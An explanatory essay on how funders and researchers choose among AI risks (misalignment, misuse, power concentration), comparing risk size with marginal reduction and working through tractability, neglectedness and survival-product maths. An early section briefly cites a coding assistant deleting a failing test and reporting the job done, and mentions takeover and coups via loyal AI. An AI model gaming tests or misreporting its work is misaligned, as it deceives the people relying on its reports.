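# Choosing which AI risk to address: size of the risk versus how much extra effort reduces it

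## The size of a risk and the reduction that extra effort buys

Governments, companies, charities and individual researchers have to decide which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) should get scarce money and working time first. Two rules are common. One is to work on the largest risk, and the other is to work wherever the next person or dollar would reduce risk the most. The rules can lead to different choices, because a very large risk may be one that nobody knows how to reduce, or one that thousands of capable people are already working on.

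The rule of putting the largest risks first comes from risk management. ISO 31000, an international standard, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then to spend effort in proportion to the expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, starts from that advice and states that "severity tells us which risks to prioritize". The rule of comparing problems by how much good extra effort would do comes from philanthropy. According to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grantmaking project that later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours then adopted and published that form.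 Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains how to estimate the good that one more unit of resources, such as a dollar or a year of labour, would do.

A foundation officer with $10 million to give away this year might have three applications to consider, one about misaligned AI systems, one about misuse and one about the concentration of power. A graduate student choosing a research field has much the same problem, but is committing a career rather than money.

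### Three risks that compete for the same money

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A minor case would be a coding assistant that deletes a failing test and then reports the job finished. The worst case is an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control from humans. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the word can refer to the intentions of a developer, a user, a community or a whole society.

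Misuse means using AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report more evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks, some of it pointing to groups with ties to states.

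Power concentration means that a small group gains largely unchecked power through control of AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that large undertakings now need many willing people; the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. A group that commanded millions of AI workers would not need to persuade people to take part. The most abrupt version is an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group seizes power with the help of AI that obeys them. This could happen, for example, if military AI systems were trained to be loyal to a head of state rather than to the law.

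Work on one AI risk can also affect others. 80,000 Hours concedes that concentrated power might lower the risks of takeover and misuse, because a sole AI developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety and fewer people would have dangerous tools. An alignment audit, which checks whether a model has hidden aims, can reduce more than one risk by making it harder for both humans and AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. The full effect of a grant is therefore the sum of its effects on every risk, and it may make one of them worse.

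### What the officer has to estimate

The total size of a risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by how bad it would be, before anyone makes an extra effort. A 1% chance of an event that would kill ten million people has a size of 100,000 expected deaths. Safety engineers use the same product and distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level after them, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains. Total size falls between the two because it includes the effect of safeguards that people have built or will build anyway, but not the extra effort under consideration.

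That makes size depend on the counterfactual baseline, which is what would happen to the risk without the extra effort. If a company is about to patch a flaw because its customers are complaining, the patch is part of the baseline, and a grant that pays for it does not reduce the risk any further.

Marginal risk reduction is how much one more unit of effort reduces the size of a risk. If one more inspector lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.9%, the marginal risk reduction is 0.1 percentage points.

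Tractability is the share of a problem that disappears when the effort going into it doubles. If a field grows from 100 people to 200 and the risk falls from 10% to 9% as a result, the doubling has removed a tenth of the problem. 80,000 Hours calls this solvability and considers it the hardest factor to score, because it requires a forecast, while the other factors are closer to measurement. It gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and which few institutes study how to prevent. Many scientists think ageing is very hard to prevent, so it is not an obvious choice.

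Crowdedness is how much effort already goes, or will soon go, into a problem; a neglected problem receives little. Global health is crowded, receiving about $300 billion a year by 80,000 Hours' figures, while factory farming receives less than $100 million. Crowding matters because people tend to do the easiest useful things first, so later effort achieves less. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares this to picking the low-hanging fruit. The decline is commonly modeled with logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of effort achieves the same amount, so each additional unit achieves less than the one before.

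### Two grants

Suppose the officer has narrowed the choice to two grants that cost the same and address equally bad harms. The numbers are invented.

| | Risk before the grant | Risk after the grant | Percentage points removed | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger risk | 20% | 19.9% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Smaller risk | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 10% |

The 20% risk is four times as large, so the size rule favors it. The marginal rule favors the 5% risk, because the same money removes five times as much risk there. In a thousand worlds like this one, spending the grant on the 5% risk would prevent five catastrophes, compared with one if it went to the 20% risk.

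The result depends on several things that the table hides. If the harm behind the 20% risk were five times as bad as the other, the two grants would tie, and by then the larger risk would be twenty times the size of the smaller one. The counterfactual baseline can also wipe out the difference. Say there is an 80% chance that some other donor would pay for the smaller risk's project anyway. The officer's money then makes a difference only one time in five, and the expected reduction drops from 0.5 points to 0.1, which is another tie. (Not quite, perhaps: the other donor would still have its money and might spend it on something useful. A full account would credit the officer with that too.)

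The table gives the reductions, but a real officer would have to guess whether a grant cuts the chance of a one-off catastrophe by 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points, and no later event would show whether the guess was right. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the effectiveness. Its staff feel reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of a hundred, and they treat a gap of three or less as a close call. The smaller risk's fivefold advantage in the table comes to about 1.4 points. By that standard, if the officer's figures were estimates of the usual kind, the advantage would be too small to settle the choice.

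### Why size still matters

The size of a risk limits how much effort can reduce it. If the 5% risk were instead 0.05%, a grant that eliminated it would remove only 0.05 percentage points, half of what the same money takes off the 20% risk, even though the grant barely changes that larger risk. Size also limits how long a good opportunity lasts. Even if every further grant worked as well as the first, which is unlikely, ten grants would eliminate the original 5% risk, and the next would have to go elsewhere.

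The officer should therefore compare reductions in absolute terms. In the table, the smaller risk looks twenty times better by share removed but is only five times better by points removed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates the same principle with increases in harm, where a 5% rise in heart-attack deaths would be a much greater loss than a 5% rise in shark-attack deaths.

The more practical reason to look at size is that it is often the only quantity anyone has estimated. Experts are far more willing to estimate the probability of a catastrophe than to say how much a particular $10 million would change it. Even estimates of size are scarce in places where one might expect them. None of the AI companies covered in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) states the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability.

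An officer who knows only the sizes of the risks could reasonably assume that a grant removes the same share of any risk, say 1%. The grant would then cut the 20% risk by 0.2 percentage points and the 5% risk by 0.05, so the larger risk comes first. The size rule is therefore the marginal rule plus the assumption that an equal sum removes an equal fraction of every risk. That assumption is a fair starting point when nothing else is known about two risks. It gets weaker when there is reason to think that one field is more crowded, and large, well-known risks do tend to attract people. But often nobody has tested how tractable a neglected field is. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-driven power concentration, and says this is why it cannot yet tell how tractable the problem is.

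The size of a risk also depends on how someone defines it. 80,000 Hours warns that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. In the same way, an advocate could make misuse look more pressing than misalignment by comparing one narrow, promising part of misuse with the whole of misalignment. An analyst can guard against this by using the same definition of a risk to estimate its size and to count the people working on it, and by comparing narrow parts with other narrow parts.

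### Two meanings of "marginal"

In AI policy, "marginal risk" usually means the risk that one more AI model adds, and has nothing to do with grants. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which releasing a model "counterfactually increases risk" beyond that from existing models and other technologies. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) set out a framework for judging how much risk openly available models add beyond that of older technologies such as web search.

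A model's marginal risk, like marginal risk reduction, is measured against a baseline, but the baseline is of a different kind. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several in use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can completely change the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline that includes only 2023-level technology with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A new model may seem to add almost no risk against the second baseline, and developers sometimes cite such comparisons when they decide which safeguards a model needs.

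The marginal risk of a model, in this sense, does not measure the value of extra effort. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack is 5%, several equally capable models are already on the market, and a new one raises the risk to 5.01%. The model's marginal risk is 0.01 percentage points, but a grant to harden hospitals and power grids might still cut the total risk to 4.5%. Someone who concluded from the tiny marginal risk that preventing cyberattacks was a poor use of money would be confusing the risk one model adds with the reduction that extra money could bring.

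### The evidence that bears on the choice

To apply the marginal rule properly, the officer would need to know the size of each risk, how much each grant would change it, and the baseline for measuring that change. No single kind of evidence provides all three.

Mathematical models can show what follows from an assumption such as logarithmic returns, or how to divide a budget among several catastrophes, each with its own survival probability (the chance that it does not happen). Their inputs have to come from elsewhere. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) reports experiments that test whether people divide resources well when the aim is for humanity to survive a whole set of risks. Such experiments can reveal a bias in how funders think, but they do not show which AI risk deserves the money.

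Expert surveys come closest to measuring size. Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to rate each risk twice, once for a world that carries on as usual and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation. They warn that the gap between the two ratings may not measure tractability. The gap may vary between risks because experts think some are easier to mitigate, because they believe mitigation is already under way, or because the larger risks had further to fall. The survey's design cannot separate these explanations.

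Counts of staff and money can show how crowded a field is, but not what the people in it achieve. Estimates of what companies and governments would do without prompting help set the baseline, but they are guesses about behavior that can change within months. Published disputes over whether to put a smaller risk first are useful mainly for showing which estimate the two sides disagree about. The only long institutional record concerns pollution and other environmental hazards. The US Environmental Protection Agency once tried to put the worst risks first, and its experience can show how that rule works in an agency where law and public opinion also affect decisions.

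## Theory: how tractability and crowding set the value of extra effort

An officer who knows the size of a risk still has to work out what one more person or dollar would do to it. 80,000 Hours breaks that quantity into three ratios and multiplies them:

risk removed per extra person = (risk removed ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person)

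The ratios measure, from left to right, importance, tractability and neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel and leave the quantity on the left, so the equation is always true, which is why *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes it as "assumption-free". It is useful because people can often estimate importance and neglectedness, which leaves only tractability to guess.

Logarithmic returns turn the equation into a prediction. Call the size of a risk S, the share of it that each doubling of effort removes t, and the number of people already working on it N. Going from N people to N + x takes log₂((N + x) ÷ N) doublings; going from 100 people to 400, for example, takes two. Each doubling removes S × t, so x more people remove

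S × t × log₂((N + x) ÷ N).

When x is small beside N, the logarithm is close to 1.44 × x ÷ N. One more person therefore removes about

1.44 × S × t ÷ N.

The 1.44 is the same for every risk, so risks can be compared by size times tractability, divided by the effort already spent. If one risk is twice as large as another but has twice as many people working on it, and the two are equally tractable, one more person does the same amount of good on either.

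Parts of this framework date back at least to May 2012, when the charity evaluator GiveWell published a plan for choosing causes more systematically. It thought most large foundations chose their causes almost entirely "from the heart". GiveWell proposed to look for a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, changes that markets and voters would not bring about unaided, and a shortage of other strong philanthropists. Tractability was not a separate criterion. 80,000 Hours at first scored tractability qualitatively and later defined it in terms of doublings of effort, a change it announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. It suggested that doubling the effort might remove 10% to 100% of an easy problem, but only 1% of one where progress is slow.

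Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, asked whether a funder should spend a dollar on research now or a year later. Suppose funders have already spent z dollars on a problem, and the next dollar has a k ÷ z chance of bringing a solution this year. That dollar is then worth k × B ÷ z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. In the three-factor framework, B corresponds to importance, k to tractability and 1 ÷ z to neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework and took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. The evidence is fairly weak, because assuming that a dollar's chance of success is inversely proportional to past spending already builds in the neglectedness term.

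For a funder who is one of many, Cotton-Barratt replaced total past spending with annual spending, because an extra dollar brings the solution forward by less when others spend more each year. In the nuclear fusion example, with annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, an extra dollar would yield about $22 of expected benefit.

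### A larger and a smaller risk

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10% | 2% |
| People working on it now | 1,000 | 40 |
| Share removed by each doubling of effort | 10% | 10% |
| Percentage points removed by ten more people | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Best split of all 1,040 people | 867 | 173 |

Ten more people would increase the effort on A by 1%, or the effort on B by 25%. On A, they would reduce the risk by 10 × 0.1 × log₂(1.01) percentage points, or about 0.014. On B, they would reduce it by 2 × 0.1 × log₂(1.25) percentage points, or about 0.064, which is four and a half times as much.

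B should still get far fewer people than A. If somebody could reassign all 1,040 people, the best split would be about 867 on A and 173 on B. One more person would then do the same good on either risk, so moving people between them would not help. The next person's value is proportional to S × t ÷ N, which is equal for both risks only when N is proportional to S × t. With equal tractability, that means five people on A for each one on B. Each risk's share of the people should then match its share of the combined risk. B has a sixth of the combined risk but only about 4% of the people, so the next person should go to B.

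Newcomers should therefore keep choosing B until it has 200 people, and after that five out of every six should choose A. Transfers can overshoot. Moving 133 people from A to B would lower the combined risk by about 0.22 points, but moving 500 would raise it by about 0.25, because halving the effort on A adds a full point there and the gain on B is only three quarters of a point. (Adding the two risks together like this ignores the effect of one risk on the value of reducing another.)

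Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that the framework can guide an individual at the margin but is unsuitable for entire research communities, influential intellectuals or grantmakers. If a whole community stopped working on its popular problems, those problems would become far more neglected.

The warning applies fully to the shortcut S × t ÷ N, which holds only for small additions. A large funder can still use the logarithm. If $200,000 pays one person for a year, the officer's $10 million pays for 50. Spending the grant on B would more than double the field and remove 0.23 points, compared with 0.07 on A. The shortcut would give 0.36 for B, which is more than 50% too high. A community whose members all follow the same advice has a harder problem, because they need to agree on what share of them should work on each risk and then on who works on which.

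The example also treats effort as one thing, but the officer has money and the student has working time. Feng, a recent critic of neglectedness as a criterion, points out that a field can have plenty of funding and still lack people with the right skills, and that money moves between fields much faster than talent does. One simple model defines effective effort as the square root of the product of money and the number of people. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so under logarithmic returns the value of one more person depends on how many people there are and not on how much money there is. On this model the officer should measure crowding in dollars and the student in people. The student also has to consider personal fit, which 80,000 Hours counts as a fourth factor. Someone who would be five times as productive on A as on B has no reason to prefer B, even with the numbers in the table.

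### Why each doubling might achieve the same

Returns to effort can be logarithmic because nobody knows how hard a problem is. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt models a problem that is solved completely once spending reaches an unknown threshold. If the threshold is as likely to lie between $1 million and $2 million as between $2 million and $4 million, or between $4 million and $8 million, each doubling of spending has the same chance of solving the problem. A funder who thinks there is a 50% chance of solving a problem within a thousandfold increase in effort, which is about ten doublings, should expect a 5% chance from each.

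A whole field can have roughly logarithmic returns even when each of its problems takes a definite, known amount of work. Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to their value. If about as many problems need 1,000 units of work as need 100, the harder group takes ten times the effort to solve and yields about the same benefit. The pattern roughly holds even if researchers know nothing about difficulty and work on everything at once. In a spreadsheet test with 100 problems, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, where logarithmic returns would have cut it by 2. With 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

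In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) finds support for the logarithmic approximation in data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research. None of these cases involves preventing a one-off catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt also expects the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field, and a risk that only a few dozen people work on is near the beginning.

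### Equal tractability as a default

Toby Ord states the general form of the A and B result in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks, which could permanently destroy humanity's potential. His principle of proportionality says that the ideal global portfolio gives each risk resources in proportion to its share of the total risk, if all the risks are equally tractable or if nobody knows which is more so. An individual should then help to bring the actual portfolio closer to the ideal one. Ord credits the point to Cotton-Barratt, who had conjectured something similar without proving it. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people who know the benefits of solving various problems, but not the difficulty, should work on all of them in parallel and divide resources in proportion to the benefits. With logarithmic returns, N must be proportional to S × t, so if t is the same for every risk,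 N is proportional to S.

Critics object that Ord estimates the probability of each risk at length but barely estimates tractability, though they allow that estimating it may have been too hard. Still, people know something about it. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation. For misaligned AI, researchers still disagree about how a catastrophe would unfold. A funder might reasonably expect a doubling of effort to remove a larger share of pandemic risk than of AI risk, and the ideal shares of funding would then not be proportional to the sizes of the risks.

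In the A and B example, if doubling the effort on B removed only 2% of the risk instead of 10%, the next person would do as much good on A as on B, and the present division of 1,000 people on A and 40 on B would already be the best one. Someone who knew only the size of each risk and how many people work on it could not tell whether B was badly neglected or had the right number of people.

Thomas Kwa has argued that tractability cannot vary enormously between causes. Kwa imagines two people discussing a cause that is 300 times larger than another. One suggests that the larger cause may be 100 times less tractable, so the smaller one still deserves a good deal of money. Kwa thinks that claiming a 100-fold difference in tractability is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

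If a baseline problem has a 10% chance of being solved with each doubling of effort, a problem ten times less tractable has a 1% chance per doubling. It would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort, to have a 10% chance of solving it. Most solvable problems look easier than that. Kwa's examples include starting a Mars colony, which would surely have a better than 10% chance with a thousand times the resources. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be practically certain to be solved by one doubling, and large neglected problems like that are rare. Most problems that people seriously compare should therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

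Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion in 2014. In the model with an unknown threshold, the effort a problem may still need affects its tractability only logarithmically. If two problems have the same chance of eventual success, one that might take ten times the effort so far is only ten times as tractable as one that might take ten billion times.

Kwa's argument assumes that returns are logarithmic, that the problem is solvable in principle, and that people have some idea of how to attack it. Most replies concern the first assumption. Someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure should expect logarithmic returns, but people often know something. For example, a student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem and tried every available technique may be right to think that another 100 hours would have less than a 1% chance of solving it. Kwa answers that an estimate this low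 requires strong evidence, and that researchers, unlike the student, can usually learn new techniques.

Another reply is that very different problems look about equally tractable partly because people tend to define a problem as the part that is still unsolved. Fewer than one person in ten is undernourished, yet hardly anybody describes world hunger as more than 90% solved. The hundredfold range also leaves out the possibility that some work on a risk may increase it, making tractability zero or negative.

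In Kwa's example, one problem is 300 times the size of another, so a hundredfold range in tractability cannot make up for the difference. Misalignment, misuse and power concentration may well be much closer in size than that, and a tenfold difference in tractability, which Kwa's argument allows, would then be enough to reverse their order.

### Returns that do not follow the curve

People have known since the framework's early days that it does not fit every case. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* lists a 2016 essay by Michael Dickens on the exceptions, written the same year as 80,000 Hours' original presentation of the framework.

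In some jobs, each further step costs the same however much is already done. Suppose that 5,000 equally exposed hospitals run the same vulnerable software and each repair costs $20,000. The 4,000th repair prevents as much harm as the first, so a funder can ignore the number of earlier repairs and multiply the size of the risk by the share of it that one dollar removes to get the value of an extra dollar.

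In other cases the next doubling achieves almost nothing. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would not have created a noticeable chance of success, because nobody could develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people for that price. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Legislation has thresholds too, since a bill that needs a majority of 100 votes fails with 49 just as it does with ten.

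In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi thinks that critics who want effective altruists to pursue political reform should focus on cases where effort must pass a threshold to succeed. Broi argues that the movement's core principles allow political reform, and that critics should instead target its working assumptions about diminishing returns and low-hanging fruit. Yet thresholds often matter less to a funder's decision than to the outcome, because the funder does not know where they are. Broi notes that a donor to a 2016 US presidential campaign could only estimate the effect on the candidate's probability of winning, and would expect several donors to have an effect roughly proportional to their number. Suppose a campaign for a law will succeed at some cost between $1 million and $10 million, with every amount equally likely. Each million after the first then adds about 11 percentage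 points to the chance of success. A formula that assumes smooth returns does worse when the threshold is known and far away.

Very small fields may have increasing returns. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius once thought it an advantage that apparently nobody was working on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. saulius now also sees a disadvantage, because the first people to enter a field have to do set-up work, such as gathering knowledge that nobody has yet collected. The formula requires dividing by zero when nobody is working on a risk. If B had one person instead of 40, a second would count as a doubling and would remove 0.2 percentage points, as much as 149 extra people on A. That is hard to believe, because the second person might spend the first year finding out what the problem is. A tiny field may also have no organisations to fund, as one analyst found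 when looking into adaptation to extreme heat.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports in *Strategic Cause Selection* that the first dollars spent in a very neglected field can be especially effective. Its best example is lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year and used to receive about $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving launched a fund in 2024 that spent $42 million in its first year. But people already knew how to reduce lead exposure. After authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. The example shows what early money can do when a remedy exists, so it is a poor guide to fields that still have to find one.

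A problem may also have no plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming remarked that nobody at Bell Labs in his time worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a way to begin, although any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. The tractability of such a problem is close to zero, and neither size nor neglect makes up for that. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have taken a similar view of the core of misalignment, the problem they work on. Such judgements can go out of date. Coefficient Giving has found that problems that look intractable in year two may be tractable by year five, and it now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it did at first. Its example is the movement to build more housing, which it supported early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California.

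### Whether neglect is a good sign

Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against giving neglectedness too much weight. It is often the easiest factor to estimate, and they find that researchers dismiss problems just because other people are interested in them. The product of all three factors should guide the choice. They also rated twelve AI safety problems from one to three dots on each factor. Using machine learning for cyberdefense is one of only two problems with fewer than three dots for importance, but it has three for both neglectedness and tractability. Multiplying the dots, which is a crude method, ties it with three alignment problems for the highest score. Building systems that can do original moral philosophy is just as neglected and has more dots for importance, but it scores half as much because it has only one dot for tractability. These are rough ratings from 2022, and the field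 has changed a great deal since.

A more basic objection is that other people may have had good reasons to stay away. If all funders shared the same values and information, and kept moving their money to wherever it did the most good, the last dollar would achieve the same in every cause that received any. A newcomer could then learn nothing from crowding, and the causes with no money would be the worst ones. Real funders do not meet these conditions, but some know things a newcomer does not. A low headcount is therefore partly evidence that a risk is smaller or harder to reduce than it looks, as in the version of the example where 40 people was the right number for B.

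The reason a problem is neglected affects how valuable extra work on it is likely to be. Having few people working on it is a better sign if the reason has nothing to do with how much good the work would do. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several such reasons: the harm is rare or far in the future, it falls on people who have no part in the decision, the work needs skills that most researchers lack, or the subject does not seem respectable. GiveWell's 2012 search for problems that markets and voters would neglect rested on the same idea.

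Extra money may do more good in tuberculosis research than in cancer research, even though cancer kills more people. According to Coefficient Giving, cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research funding. If the two were equally tractable, the next dollar of tuberculosis research would be worth about twelve times as much as the next dollar of cancer research. Tuberculosis mostly kills people in poor countries, which may explain much of the funding gap. Cancer research may still have more promising leads, and we can't tell from the spending figures whether it does.

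Some critics argue that avoiding crowded fields means missing them just as they take off. Feng accepts that neglect is informative for work such as distributing bed nets, where each unit does good independently of the others. But Feng thinks solar power is different because its returns follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Renewable energy, mostly solar, attracted $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. More panels make it worthwhile to build storage and new grid connections, which make further panels more valuable. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues similarly for joining mainstream social movements that are already bringing change.

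Feng may be right about solar, but does not estimate what the next dollar would achieve there compared with a less popular technology such as geothermal power. The cost of solar panels falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of total production, and Cotton-Barratt counts such experience curves as evidence for logarithmic returns. Increasing returns would therefore have to come from storage, grids and the other industries that grow up around the panels.

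A crowded field can be attractive because of the funders already in it. In 2012, GiveWell thought it was partly valid to avoid global health on the grounds that the Gates Foundation was probably finding the best opportunities. But it added that if the strong funders in a field keep getting excellent results, there may be room for more. Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell, says that over the past decade it has come to give size significantly more weight relative to the other factors. It says it no longer requires a cause to be neglected, because it finds good opportunities in crowded fields when the problem is important enough. This is the funder's own account of its record, published without a comparison of returns.

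## Theory: dividing a budget among several risks at once

The calculation of the best split between risks A and B added the two risks together, which assumes that a percentage point of reduction is worth the same in either. That works for harms people can recover from. For example, a city that has lived through a flood still gains from avoiding an epidemic. But after extinction, no other catastrophe can cause further loss. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on how economists should treat the end of humanity, represents this in the standard welfare formula with a term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction.

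To survive, humanity has to escape every threat of this kind. If the threats are independent, meaning that one catastrophe doesn't change the probability of another, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the separate survival probabilities. With a 20% risk and a 5% risk, that is 80% × 95%, or 76%. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) gives the same rule for any number of threats. It initially assumes that every survival probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The average is one half, so the chance of surviving three threats is one in eight. Small risks also add up, so ten independent risks of 5% leave about a 60% chance of survival.

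Under the product rule, taking a percentage point off the larger risk is worth more than taking one off the smaller risk. Across a thousand worlds that each face the 20% risk and the 5% risk, a grant that takes one point off the 5% risk prevents ten catastrophes on average, but the other catastrophe still happens in two of those ten worlds, so the grant saves eight worlds. A grant that takes one point off the 20% risk also prevents ten, but the other catastrophe happens in only one in twenty of those worlds, so this grant saves nine and a half worlds on average.

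Cutting one risk by a percentage point therefore raises overall survival by one point times the chance of surviving the other risk. A point off the 20% risk adds 0.95 points and a point off the 5% risk adds 0.80, so the larger risk has an advantage of 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19. This advantage is small, even though one risk is four times the size of the other, because it depends on the ratio of the survival chances and not the ratio of the risks. The foundation officer's two grants, which took 0.1 points off a 20% risk and 0.5 points off a 5% risk, would add 0.095 and 0.4 points to overall survival, so the smaller risk's lead shrinks from fivefold to a little over fourfold.

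### The rule for dividing the money

Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget under the product rule. In their model, the chance of surviving a risk is

s + a × v,

where s is the survival probability before any spending, v is the fraction of the budget that goes to the risk, and a is its addressability, the gain in survival that the whole budget would buy. The funder chooses the fractions that make the product of these chances as large as possible.

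How to divide the budget depends on each risk's ratio s ÷ a, called its complacency, where s is the chance of surviving the risk without the budget and a is how much the whole budget would add to that chance. The risks with the lowest ratios come first. The inverse, a ÷ s, is the proportional increase in survival that the whole budget would bring. For example, raising the chance of surviving one risk from 80% to 83% multiplies that chance by 1.0375. Overall survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, so it rises by the same proportion. A funder choosing one risk should therefore look for the largest proportional increase, and needs the percentage-point increase only to calculate it.

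Redefining a risk also does not change its ratio. Suppose an analyst splits the 20% risk into several independent parts and looks only at the one the money would affect. The chance of survival and the points the money adds are both larger for that part than for the whole risk, by the same factor, so s ÷ a stays the same. An advocate therefore cannot move a risk up or down this ranking by redrawing its boundaries.

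Suppose the budget would add 3 points to the 80% chance of surviving the larger risk. Whether the money should go there depends on what it would do for the smaller risk, and half a point is enough to change the answer. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk, if the budget adds 4 points | Smaller risk, if the budget adds 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival before spending | 80% | 95% | 95% |
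| Survival with the whole budget | 83% | 99% | 98.5% |
| s ÷ a | 26.7 | 23.75 | 27.1 |
| Overall survival if this risk gets everything | 78.85% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

With no spending, overall survival is 76%. If the budget would add 4 points to the smaller risk's survival probability, the smaller risk should get the money. If it would add only 3.5, the larger risk should get it, even though its survival probability would rise by only 3 points. The two options tie at about 3.56 points, which is 3 × 95 ÷ 80.

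So far the whole budget has gone to one risk, but sometimes a funder should split it. Spending on a risk raises its survival probability and therefore its ratio, and spending the whole budget on one risk raises its ratio by exactly 1. The best plan is to fund the risk with the lowest ratio until its ratio equals the next lowest, then fund both equally until their ratios equal the third lowest. If the budget runs out before the first risk's ratio reaches the second's, the first risk gets everything.

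In the 4-point case, the smaller risk gets the entire budget because its ratio rises only from 23.75 to 24.75, still well below the larger risk's 26.7. In the 3.5-point case, the ratios start only 0.48 apart. The larger risk gets the first 48% of the money and the two split the rest equally, for a final split of about 74% to 26%. This improves overall survival by less than 0.01 points compared with giving everything to the larger risk, so getting the split right makes little difference.

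Spreading the budget matters much more when survival is unlikely and money can change it a great deal. Elga and colleagues give an example with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both risks is then 3.6% (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% × 80%). If each improvement would use up the whole budget, the ratios of survival probability to possible gain are 0.8 and 1, and the funder should do some of both. Putting 60% of the money into the worse risk and 40% into the other gives a 3.9% chance of surviving both (7% × 56%).

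### How large the advantage is in practice

Few people think humanity's chance of survival is as low as 4%. Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, posted a summary of the paper on the EA Forum with an example in which three catastrophes had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%. A reader, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that this left humanity less than one chance in a thousand of avoiding all three. Grilo thinks the chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%. If so, a funder can add up the reductions in each risk and, ignoring diminishing returns, spend everything on the risk that a dollar reduces by the most percentage points.

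Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero. Grilo replied that the risks need not be so low, and that 10% or less would do. For two risks r₁ and r₂, small reductions d₁ and d₂ raise overall survival by

(1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂,

leaving out a tiny term that multiplies the two reductions together. If neither risk is above 10%, both brackets lie between 0.9 and 1, and the total is close to d₁ + d₂.

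Elga calculated that with survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, a small improvement on the larger risk adds 10% more to overall survival than an equal improvement on the smaller one. With 80% and 99%, it adds about 24% more. Elga called the difference modest when the survival probabilities are above 90%, and noted that Toby Ord makes the point about risks near zero in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. *A critique of The Precipice* praises the book's mathematics for combining several risks into one total.

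When a funder could eliminate one of two risks altogether, eliminating the larger one gains disproportionately more. With risks of 20% and 5%, overall survival is 76%. Eliminating the 20% risk raises survival to 95%, a gain of 19 points, while eliminating the 5% risk raises it by 4 points. The larger risk is four times as big, but eliminating it gains 4.75 times as much. With risks of 90% and 10%, overall survival is 9%. Eliminating the 90% risk gains 81 points, and eliminating the 10% risk gains 1.

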